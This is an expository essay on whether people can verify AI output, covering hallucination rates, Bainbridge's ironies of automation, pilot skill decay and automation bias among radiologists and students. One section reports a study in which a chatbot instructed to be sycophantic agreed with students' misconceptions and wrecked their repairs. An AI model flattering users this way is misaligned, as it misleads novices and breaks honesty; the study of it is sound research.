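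There is good evidence that error rates are falling. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about stroke care. In October 2025, GPT-5 produced two hallucinations and Gemini 2.5 Pro three. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 produced none, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors of any kind that the evaluation counted. The numbers are small, but they fell for most leading models.

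OpenAI reports that scores on its internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 percent for Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed these figures to 9.4 and 2 percent on launch day and then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI had not published the number of test items. The drop is large with either pair of figures, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

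Package names are an exception. The lowest error rate among the five models tested in 2026 was about the same as the 3.59 percent of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study of 2024 models. This shows that a newer model is not always more accurate, but not that the best models have stopped improving, because the five did not include the strongest models of 2026.

Falling error rates weaken the first premise of the paradox, that somebody has to check, but more for some tasks than for others. A reader who trusted the best models on stroke-care questions like those in the Japanese test would seldom have gone wrong. In finance, Astra's 0.9 percent is about one response in 110, far more frequent than the Pentium's one wrong division in nine billion. A firm that ordered 1,000 such reports a week would get about nine with a hallucinated claim, without knowing which ones.

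Hallucination tests mostly count fabricated and false claims, which a checker can often look up. They are less informative about omissions and misread questions. If models improve fastest on the errors these tests measure, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only an expert can notice. That would weaken the paradox's premise that AI output is unreliable but strengthen its premise that checking takes expertise.

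## What did Bainbridge's ironies of automation predict?

If only an expert can notice the errors that remain, it matters a lot whether people who work alongside automatic systems keep their expertise. Industrial engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where a control system keeps variables such as temperature and pressure on target and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people would expect. Her main irony is that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more may depend on its human operator.

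### The jobs that automation leaves behind

Designers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable and inefficient. Bainbridge pointed out that designers' own mistakes can also be a major source of trouble in running the plant, though she admitted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Her bigger objection was that designers who try to get rid of operators still leave them every task the designers couldn't think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. They are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

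People are bad at monitoring displays where very little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator who has seen it work for months won't be looking. The classic way to make operators pay attention was to have them keep a log, but this doesn't help much because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

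Even an alert operator has difficulty checking a system that the company installed because it does the job better than a person. Where the rules for a decision are exact, a computer applies them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check each step as it runs and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. And if human judgement wasn't good enough to do the job, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

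### Why taking over needs practice

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automated process may now perform like the beginner. It is also hard for that operator to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from a clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because operators do it only when something has gone wrong.

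Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and hadn't thought about since. She also argued that people develop this knowledge in the first place only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it.

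An operator also needs a picture of the plant's current state, which Bainbridge called working storage. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to take over suddenly must either act on very little information or take time to learn more, and there may not be enough time. An engineer faces a similar problem when her AI agent has changed forty files since she last looked.

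Finally, Bainbridge reported, without giving data, that people were worried about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of 1983, which were therefore "riding on their skills", and later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's most direct remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they must provide practice on a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions need a highly realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that plants trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence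 the instructions lacked.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Control systems can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't find the step where the disagreement starts. A process that is simple and cheap to stop should stop automatically. She thought nobody should build a plant that could fail within seconds if no automatic response was reliable enough and the damage would be unacceptable.

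Some remedies backfire. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators alert but would also teach them to distrust it. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also wondered whether operators would learn less about a process from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea that a solution can make the problem worse to the main tools of the human factors field: training, procedures, design and automation itself.

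### What pilots lose

Aviation offers a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because airlines automated their cockpits long ago and researchers can put working pilots in a simulator and switch the automation off. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) built on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations, deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues asked whether the same difference appears in pilots who fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation.

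The researchers recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average. The simulator copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out orders but offered no advice. In the hand-flying part, the pilots flew with the full autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed which control inputs to make, then by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying by hand from basic instruments in their normal work. On the arrival stage, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot, 11 of 48 with the display and 7 of 48 with basic instruments, differences small enough to be chance. The clearest trouble came after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

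Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the computer that normally guides the aircraft, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, which suggests that they remembered the procedure. But seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must either land or abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no error. The pilots made the serious mistakes because they failed to look at the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what had to happen next.

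The last part of the experiment comes closest to testing verification. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made three instruments give false readings. Pilots could check the altimeter and the heading indicator against correct instruments elsewhere in the cockpit, but every airspeed reading was wrong.

| False reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who cross-checked | Pilots who diagnosed the fault | What happened |
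|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew on until the stall warning went off |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, even without the warning system, so this part of the experiment doesn't support Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring. However, pilots who know that researchers are grading them are probably more alert than pilots on a quiet night flight. They did worse at responding to the problem. About a third never looked at the other altimeter or heading indicator, and half of the 16 set off the stall warning four times or more. Pilots who said that their airline's refresher training sometimes covered puzzling readings did no better than the rest, which fits Bainbridge's doubts about simulators. This may be because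 such training repeats a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but naturally inattentive pilots would also let their minds wander more and navigate worse without having lost any skill. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show how much skill they had lost, and the navigation tasks may have been harder than the hand-flying. Still, the gap between navigation and hand-flying matches the results of the 1971 experiment, which tested pilots before and after a break, and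 research reviewed by Gan and Gan, in which unused cognitive skills decayed faster than physical ones.

Larger studies found more damage to hand-flying itself. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from basic instruments and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school or total flying hours. An earlier simulator study of 57 Airbus pilots by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, also found that practice and training made a significant difference. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline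 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had an examiner grade pilots on a demanding manual flight, and a significant proportion flew poorly. Their performance, including their control of airspeed, depended on their recent hand-flying rather than their longer-term experience. Other research has linked poor airspeed control to many accidents, and Ebbatson opens with one. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand in fairly good weather and found themselves slightly too high, which they should have been able to correct. The pilot couldn't steady the approach, and the aircraft oscillated, lost speed and struck its tail on the runway. Bainbridge described a similar problem in plant operators, who make a process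 oscillate around its target when they are out of practice.

These results conflict with those of Casner and colleagues less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged every small deviation, and Ebbatson also analysed control movements, which revealed differences that the flight path alone did not. Bainbridge had predicted that a physical skill would lose its refinements first, and finer measures would detect that loss earlier. None of the three studies assigned pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. But total hours were a poor predictor, and past experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice, which counts against the explanation that the weaker pilots just had less experience.

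### The ironies of generative AI

In *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, half of them at Microsoft Research, looked for the same problems in studies of people working with AI. Many of the studies concern GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. The paper sorts the problems into four ironies.

The programmer's job shifts from writing code to evaluating it, which some programmers compared to proofreading. People understand code less well when they didn't write it, and participants in several studies had trouble finding errors in unfamiliar code because they had no intuition about where a bug might be. A large volume of output makes checking harder. When stock exchange traders had to monitor automated trades instead of making them, they couldn't keep up in real time, so they took a broader view of the market and missed more trades. Copilot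 users faced with many suggestions similarly scanned for keywords instead of reading.

AI also changes how work is done. When paper mills moved operators into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Similarly, a programmer who gets an answer from Copilot doesn't see the competing answers and arguments they would find on a question-and-answer website. Prompting the tool and adapting its output are new tasks.

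Interruptions are the third irony. One experienced programmer knew exactly what to write, but stopped to see whether Copilot had suggested something better. Long suggestions were the most distracting, because people felt they had to read them.

The remaining irony is that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. An autopilot relieves pilots on a straight flight, when they have little to do, and adds to their work during landing, when they have to reprogram it. Programmers got the most from Copilot by breaking a problem into small pieces, but Copilot couldn't help with that step, which was the difficult part. In one comparison with ordinary autocomplete, programmers using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often, and those who finished were no faster.

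Simkute and colleagues recommend tools that show which parts of the code a suggestion relies on, hold suggestions back until a natural pause, and let users decide which tasks to hand over. That follows Bainbridge's advice that people should be able to see what the computer is doing. But their evidence comes from tools available by early 2024, and programmers may no longer have to divide the work into parts themselves when an agent plans and writes a whole program. Because they were explaining lost productivity, they also don't discuss the loss of skill, the irony that matters most to the verification paradox.

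### How well the argument carries over

A plant operator steps in rarely and sometimes has only seconds to act, whereas a lawyer who uses AI to draft documents has to judge every one but can usually take an afternoon to do it.

The extra time weakens several of Bainbridge's points. A legal brief doesn't change while the lawyer reads it, so she can work through it at her own pace, and checking it takes no manual skill. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The pilots who failed to cross-check an altimeter were also flying an aircraft, and someone in a quiet office would probably do better. Nearly every chatbot user can also use the simplest remedy, shutting the process down, by throwing away a bad draft. But supervising an agent that is acting on live systems is closer to running an industrial plant.

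Frequent errors may also keep people in practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience thinking about the process in their normal work. Someone who checks twenty AI answers a day is more like those operators than like one who waits months for a fault. But this works only if people check the answers properly and find out whether their judgments were right, because Bainbridge held that knowledge develops through feedback. That feedback may be missing, for example when a lawyer overlooks a weak argument and never hears about it.

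Bainbridge's demand that machines should fail obviously applies more strongly to language models, because their wrong answers read as fluently as their correct ones. The pilots who spotted the faulty altimeter could compare it with other instruments or with how the aircraft was behaving, but someone reading a legal memo written by a model has to find an independent source to check it against.

Checking a memo or a program takes cognitive skill, the kind that faded in the 1971 experiment and was weak in the pilots Casner and colleagues tested. Navigation differs greatly from legal reasoning, so these results only suggest that a checker's expertise fades easily. But a checker's lost skill matters in any document that contains an error, whereas a plant operator's matters only in an emergency.

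The concern about the next generation is also stronger. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying depends on pilots having first mastered the skill, and that less emphasis on it in training could invalidate the result. Students can use a language model from the first day of a course, before they have mastered anything. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to people who supervise AI agents. It suggests that a trade may emerge for "AI fixers", who keep their skills by doing the work themselves and step in when the AI fails. Friedrichsen claims that the skill loss isn't visible yet because people have only just started using agents. His evidence is that his own coding has slowed since he stopped doing it daily, which is an example of disuse unrelated to AI.

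Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies better to a model that rarely makes mistakes than to one that often does. In the financial test described earlier, the best model made a hallucinated claim in about one in 110 responses, so a person reading those responses is waiting for a rare event. The second part of *AI and the ironies of automation* describes a similar job, in which a person has to approve an agent's plans. Each plan is 50 or 100 lines long, sometimes several hundred, and written in a tone of complete conviction. Most of the plans are fine. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

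## Do experts catch AI errors that novices miss?

The second premise of the verification paradox is that catching errors takes expertise. Training the people who supervise a machine is worthwhile only if trained people catch errors that untrained people miss. The most direct test is to show experts and novices the same wrong and correct outputs, then compare how often each group catches the errors and how often it flags correct output as wrong.

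Some of the clearest tests come from radiology, because researchers can attach a false finding to a scan with a known diagnosis. The most experienced readers are usually less likely than beginners to be misled by a false finding, but in two of the three experiments below they still got about half of these cases wrong.

### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists at three levels of experience to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

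When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced readers were less than three points ahead of the least experienced. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers rated 19.8 percent correctly and the very experienced 45.5 percent. Experience made a large difference only when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that compared its junior and senior radiologists while they used an AI that was nearly always right might conclude that they were equally good.

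The very experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop in accuracy, because the baseline was reading with correct suggestions, which probably helped, rather than reading unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product, so its percentages can't be applied directly to a clinic.

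In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans. Three were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Everyone read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial software program's findings marked and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

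Without the software, the residents judged these arteries as well as the neuroradiologists did, and each group was certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. Once the software had marked the arteries, the neuroradiologists were still certain in 19 readings, but the residents were certain in only 7 and recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The residents could recognize a normal artery, but unlike the neuroradiologists, they often gave up that judgment when the software contradicted it.

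The residents' readiness to believe the software also helped them find real aneurysms. They found 69 percent working alone and all of them with the software. With only three readers in each group, one unusual reader could change the result. All the software errors in the analysis were false findings, so the experiment can't show whether specialists would notice an aneurysm that the software missed, and many readers assumed it would miss few.

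Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a larger experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

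| Study | What readers got right despite wrong advice | Least expert group | Middle group | Most expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | Normal arteries judged certainly normal | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Gaube and colleagues | X-rays diagnosed correctly | 38% | none | 50% |

The last row is calculated from the shares of physicians who got both, one or neither of the two X-rays right. Wrong advice led 28 percent of the radiologists to a wrong diagnosis both times, and another 28 percent resisted it both times. Among the other physicians, 42 percent were misled both times and 17 percent resisted both times. Gaube and colleagues concluded that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but two X-rays are too few to identify such a physician. If every radiologist had had an even chance of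 being misled on each X-ray, about a quarter would have been misled both times and a quarter would have resisted both times by luck, which is close to the observed shares.

The radiologists recognized bad advice better than the other physicians did, but it harmed both groups' diagnoses about equally. Radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice one point lower than that of correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists did 40 percent better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38 percent better. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice they believed came from an AI, but the label made no detectable difference to their diagnoses.

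### Where more experience made little difference

In other medical research, the link between expertise and resistance to AI is weaker. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* identified 11 studies that measured how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices did. The other seven found no clear relationship.

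These counts are only indirect evidence about whether experts catch more AI errors. An expert who follows an AI less often may be rejecting good advice along with bad, and a study with few participants can easily miss a real difference. Still, if expertise gave strong and general protection, more than four of the 11 studies would probably have found signs of it.

Experience may also stop helping after a certain point. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* compared how well four groups found errors in written radiology reports. People without medical training found 38 percent of the errors, physicians from other specialties 66 percent, junior radiologists 80 percent and senior radiologists 78 percent. Seniority among radiologists made no difference that the study could detect.

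*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarizes a similar test by Gertz and colleagues, in which senior radiologists did catch more errors than less senior ones, 89.3 percent against 80 percent. The test used 200 reports with planted errors such as omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Neither test used AI output, and noticing a misspelling takes no medical knowledge. But a model that drafts radiology reports could also omit something or confuse left and right, so the results are a reasonable guide to who would notice such errors.

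Both novices and experts have difficulty detecting errors in code written by language models, according to earlier work reviewed in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025). Expertise helps people understand code, but that is not the same as finding the mistakes in it. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites research in which programmers with more schooling and work experience understood source code better. It also cites a study in which understanding code was strongly related to general intelligence, so experience may not be the only reason.

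### Teachers who judged an AI's scores

A person can be an expert in one part of a task and a novice in another. This happened in a study of EduPanel (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a system of three AI agents that watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. The participants first scored 12 videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science without seeing the AI's scores. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons for each item, rated how far they agreed and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that some of its scores had been replaced with false ones, each at least two points from the original.

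Dong and colleagues analysed 26 of these seeded errors. On a scale of 1 to 5, the teachers' agreement averaged 2.73 for the false scores and 3.85 for the correct ones. The researchers summarize the difference as an area under the curve of 0.77. This is the chance that the teacher agreed less with a randomly chosen false score than with a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1.

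If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging an error, they flagged 44 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct items. This is well above guessing (d′ of about 1.13), but they still missed more than half of the errors. They caught false praise (51 percent) more often than false criticism (40 percent).

The teachers rarely changed their own scores, revising 21 percent after seeing a false AI score and 17 percent after seeing a correct one. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognize bad output but don't act on it. That reading is doubtful, because the teachers had already scored the videos themselves, and a teacher who sees that the AI's score is wrong usually has no reason to change her own. The low rate of revision matters more where the AI was right and the teacher was wrong. Scores improved somewhat in those cases. On the items the researchers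 left unaltered, the average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after the teachers saw the AI's assessment. The gain was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when the researchers used reference scores made independently of the AI.

The study had no novice group, and the researchers dropped the seeded errors for which expertise should matter most, those that a person could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video. One mistake that they had not planted shows what such errors might look like. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the process that produces egg and sperm cells, when it is actually copied before meiosis begins. Catching this mistake required expertise in biology, but the teachers were experts in teaching. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they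 lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake.

### Students whose chatbot agreed with them

Language models also tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a particular problem for novices, who have more wrong ideas for a model to agree with. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs. Each program trained a model to sort data into two classes and contained four conceptual errors that the researchers had planted.

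The students had one of two chatbots to help with each program. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on any misconceptions in a student's question. The researchers instructed one to go along with the student's beliefs, while the other had no such instruction and mostly corrected them. Students formed a theory about what was wrong with the program and then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it.

On average, the students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5 percent with the sycophantic one. The 5 percent was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. Individual results varied widely, but the difference between the chatbots was unlikely to be due to chance. The students asked about as many misguided questions with each chatbot and relied on each about equally often, so the difference came from the chatbots' responses. One student,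 who spent several exchanges trying to fix irrelevant code, explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether the chatbots had differed. Half noticed no difference, five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting, and only seven described anything like excessive agreement. Some blamed themselves, assuming they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions. On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

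Noticing the sycophancy was harder than judging whether one answer is correct, because participants had to compare the manner of two chatbots across two different tasks without knowing there was anything to compare. So the share who missed it, 71 percent, is not a miss rate for AI errors. The experiment also had no expert group, so it didn't test one student's plausible view that wrong information is easy to spot for someone who is "well-versed in the field".

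### How experts recognize an error

Before reading an answer, experts often know roughly how large a number should be or what a full explanation would include, so they notice when the answer doesn't fit. This works best for large errors. The teachers who checked EduPanel caught 29 percent of the false scores that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. Students also questioned the faulty calculator more often when its answers were further off.

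Experts can also notice what an answer leaves out, because they know what it should include. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. One question was about how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. The model correctly named four types of measurement, but the scientist noticed that it had left out the calibration settings and testing conditions, without which the measurements meant little. A layperson would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

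Experts also know where people in their field go wrong. The false findings in the aneurysm study were normal features that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a loop in an artery or a small widening where a branch begins. A neuroradiologist has probably seen many of these look-alikes. In the chest X-ray study, two cases involved places where readers often miss disease, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Physicians did much worse on those two cases when the advice was wrong than when it was correct. Gaube and colleagues say a reader had to know about these blind spots to diagnose the cases correctly. Many physicians who didn't know about them, or didn't apply that knowledge, would have had no reason to look there again.

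An expert who suspects an error can also redo the step that produced it. In another of the X-ray cases, readers may have mistaken overlapping ribs for a growth. Enlarging the image and adjusting its brightness and contrast should have revealed a hernia, air around the lung and a broken rib. All the physicians had these tools, but a reader has to know which part of the image to examine again. The scientists who judged answers about their own papers went back to the text and checked the model's figures, tables and section references. The teachers scored the videos before they saw the AI's view, which gave them their own answer to compare with it.

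### When a source or a test can replace expertise

People with little expertise can sometimes check AI output if they have the right help. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which plain-language descriptions helped people who weren't expert programmers understand and correct AI-written code. The descriptions worked best when they explained the jargon and showed what the code did when it ran. The paper also cites research in which people diagnosed errors in spreadsheet formulas more easily when the software broke the calculation into intermediate columns. Someone who can't read a long formula may still notice negative prices in one column.

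This help depends on the quality of the description. The same paper cites evidence that explanations increase people's reliance on AI recommendations even when the explanations are incorrect. If a language model writes both the code and its description, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong.

Being able to test AI output isn't always enough either, because choosing the right measure can take knowledge of the field. The students repairing machine-learning programs could test their model whenever they liked, and the program displayed several scores. In one task, the model had to pick out people with high incomes from data in which one group outnumbered the other by ten to one. A model that put everybody in the larger group would be about 91 percent accurate but useless for the task. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the students which score to improve, so the students had to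 know to ignore overall accuracy and use the F1-score, which combines the share of high earners that the model finds with the share of its picks that are correct.

Students do catch a fair number of errors in writing. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 participants looked for 12 errors planted in AI-assisted student writing: fabricated citations, logical fallacies and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. They caught 54 percent on average, and the best of the four groups caught 61 percent. The study had no experts for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors more knowledge would have revealed. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain all of them, though, because fabricated citations take little expertise to catch.

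### Knowing the field and knowing the tool

Companies that teach their staff to use AI often hope the training will also help them catch more of its mistakes. There is little direct evidence on whether experience with AI tools or expertise in the field matters more for catching errors.

In the sycophancy study, neither how often students used AI nor how familiar they were with machine learning predicted whether they noticed the excessive agreement. The machine learning result is only weak evidence that field expertise doesn't help, because nearly all the students had taken the same introductory course and knew about the same amount, so the study can't show whether knowing much more would help.

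Frequent AI use did seem to protect the students' beliefs. They rated 12 statements about each program on a scale from −100 (complete confidence in the wrong answer) to 100 (complete confidence in the right one). Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the sycophantic chatbot lowered the final ratings by about 22 points among students who used AI less and about 4 points among heavy users. The heavy users may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise. But the study had only 24 students, most of whom used chatbots every day, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

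Martin-Boyle and colleagues compare the two kinds of knowledge more directly, though with only a handful of participants. They had a developer of language models and the scientists who wrote the papers label the errors in the same 68 answers. Both used 20 of the 49 labels, only the developer used 14, and only the scientists used 15. The developer focused on how well the model extracted and processed information, while the scientists focused on whether the answers would mislead readers about the research.

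In one case, the developer and the scientist both noticed that an answer about early tests of the microphones was incomplete. The developer recorded that it lacked crucial information. The scientist knew that it had left out the first test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the equipment. The developer's skill with the tool was enough to suspect the answer, but correcting it required knowledge of the research.

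Expertise in a field doesn't include knowing which mistakes a language model is likely to make. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that most of the scientists in their study overlooked false citations partly because they may not have known that models commonly invent them, and partly because checking references takes a lot of time. People can learn about invented citations from a checklist in a few minutes, but learning which microphone test came first, and why it mattered, takes much longer.

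## Why do people miss errors they are able to catch?

The scientists who overlooked false citations to their own papers could easily have looked the citations up. People can have the skill to check something and still not check it, or check it badly.

### Automation bias in the flight simulator

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias with simulated flights. In their terms, an omission error is missing a problem that an automated aid doesn't announce, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong instruction.

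*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

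Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

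Doubting a machine doesn't necessarily make people check it. The students with the aid underrated it, estimating that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots in 1998. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

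Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that experts show automation bias too, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention.

The conclusion about training is slightly too pessimistic. Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, different instructions about the automated aid. Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions, adding the word "Verify" to each one, and having a second person help monitor the display had no detectable effect. But students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed fewer wrong instructions than students who heard only that they could verify. They still followed an average of 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 in the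 other group, and the lesson had no effect on omission errors.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't look at the contrary evidence, some look at it and discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. In two earlier studies described in the paper, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis of a fault in a simulated life-support system. Most of these people had not checked all the relevant information, and only a minority of the participants who had checked it made the mistake. This suggests that automation bias is mostly a failure to look. But looking without taking the evidence in is harder to detect, because a record of what the person opened would show a complete check.

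### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

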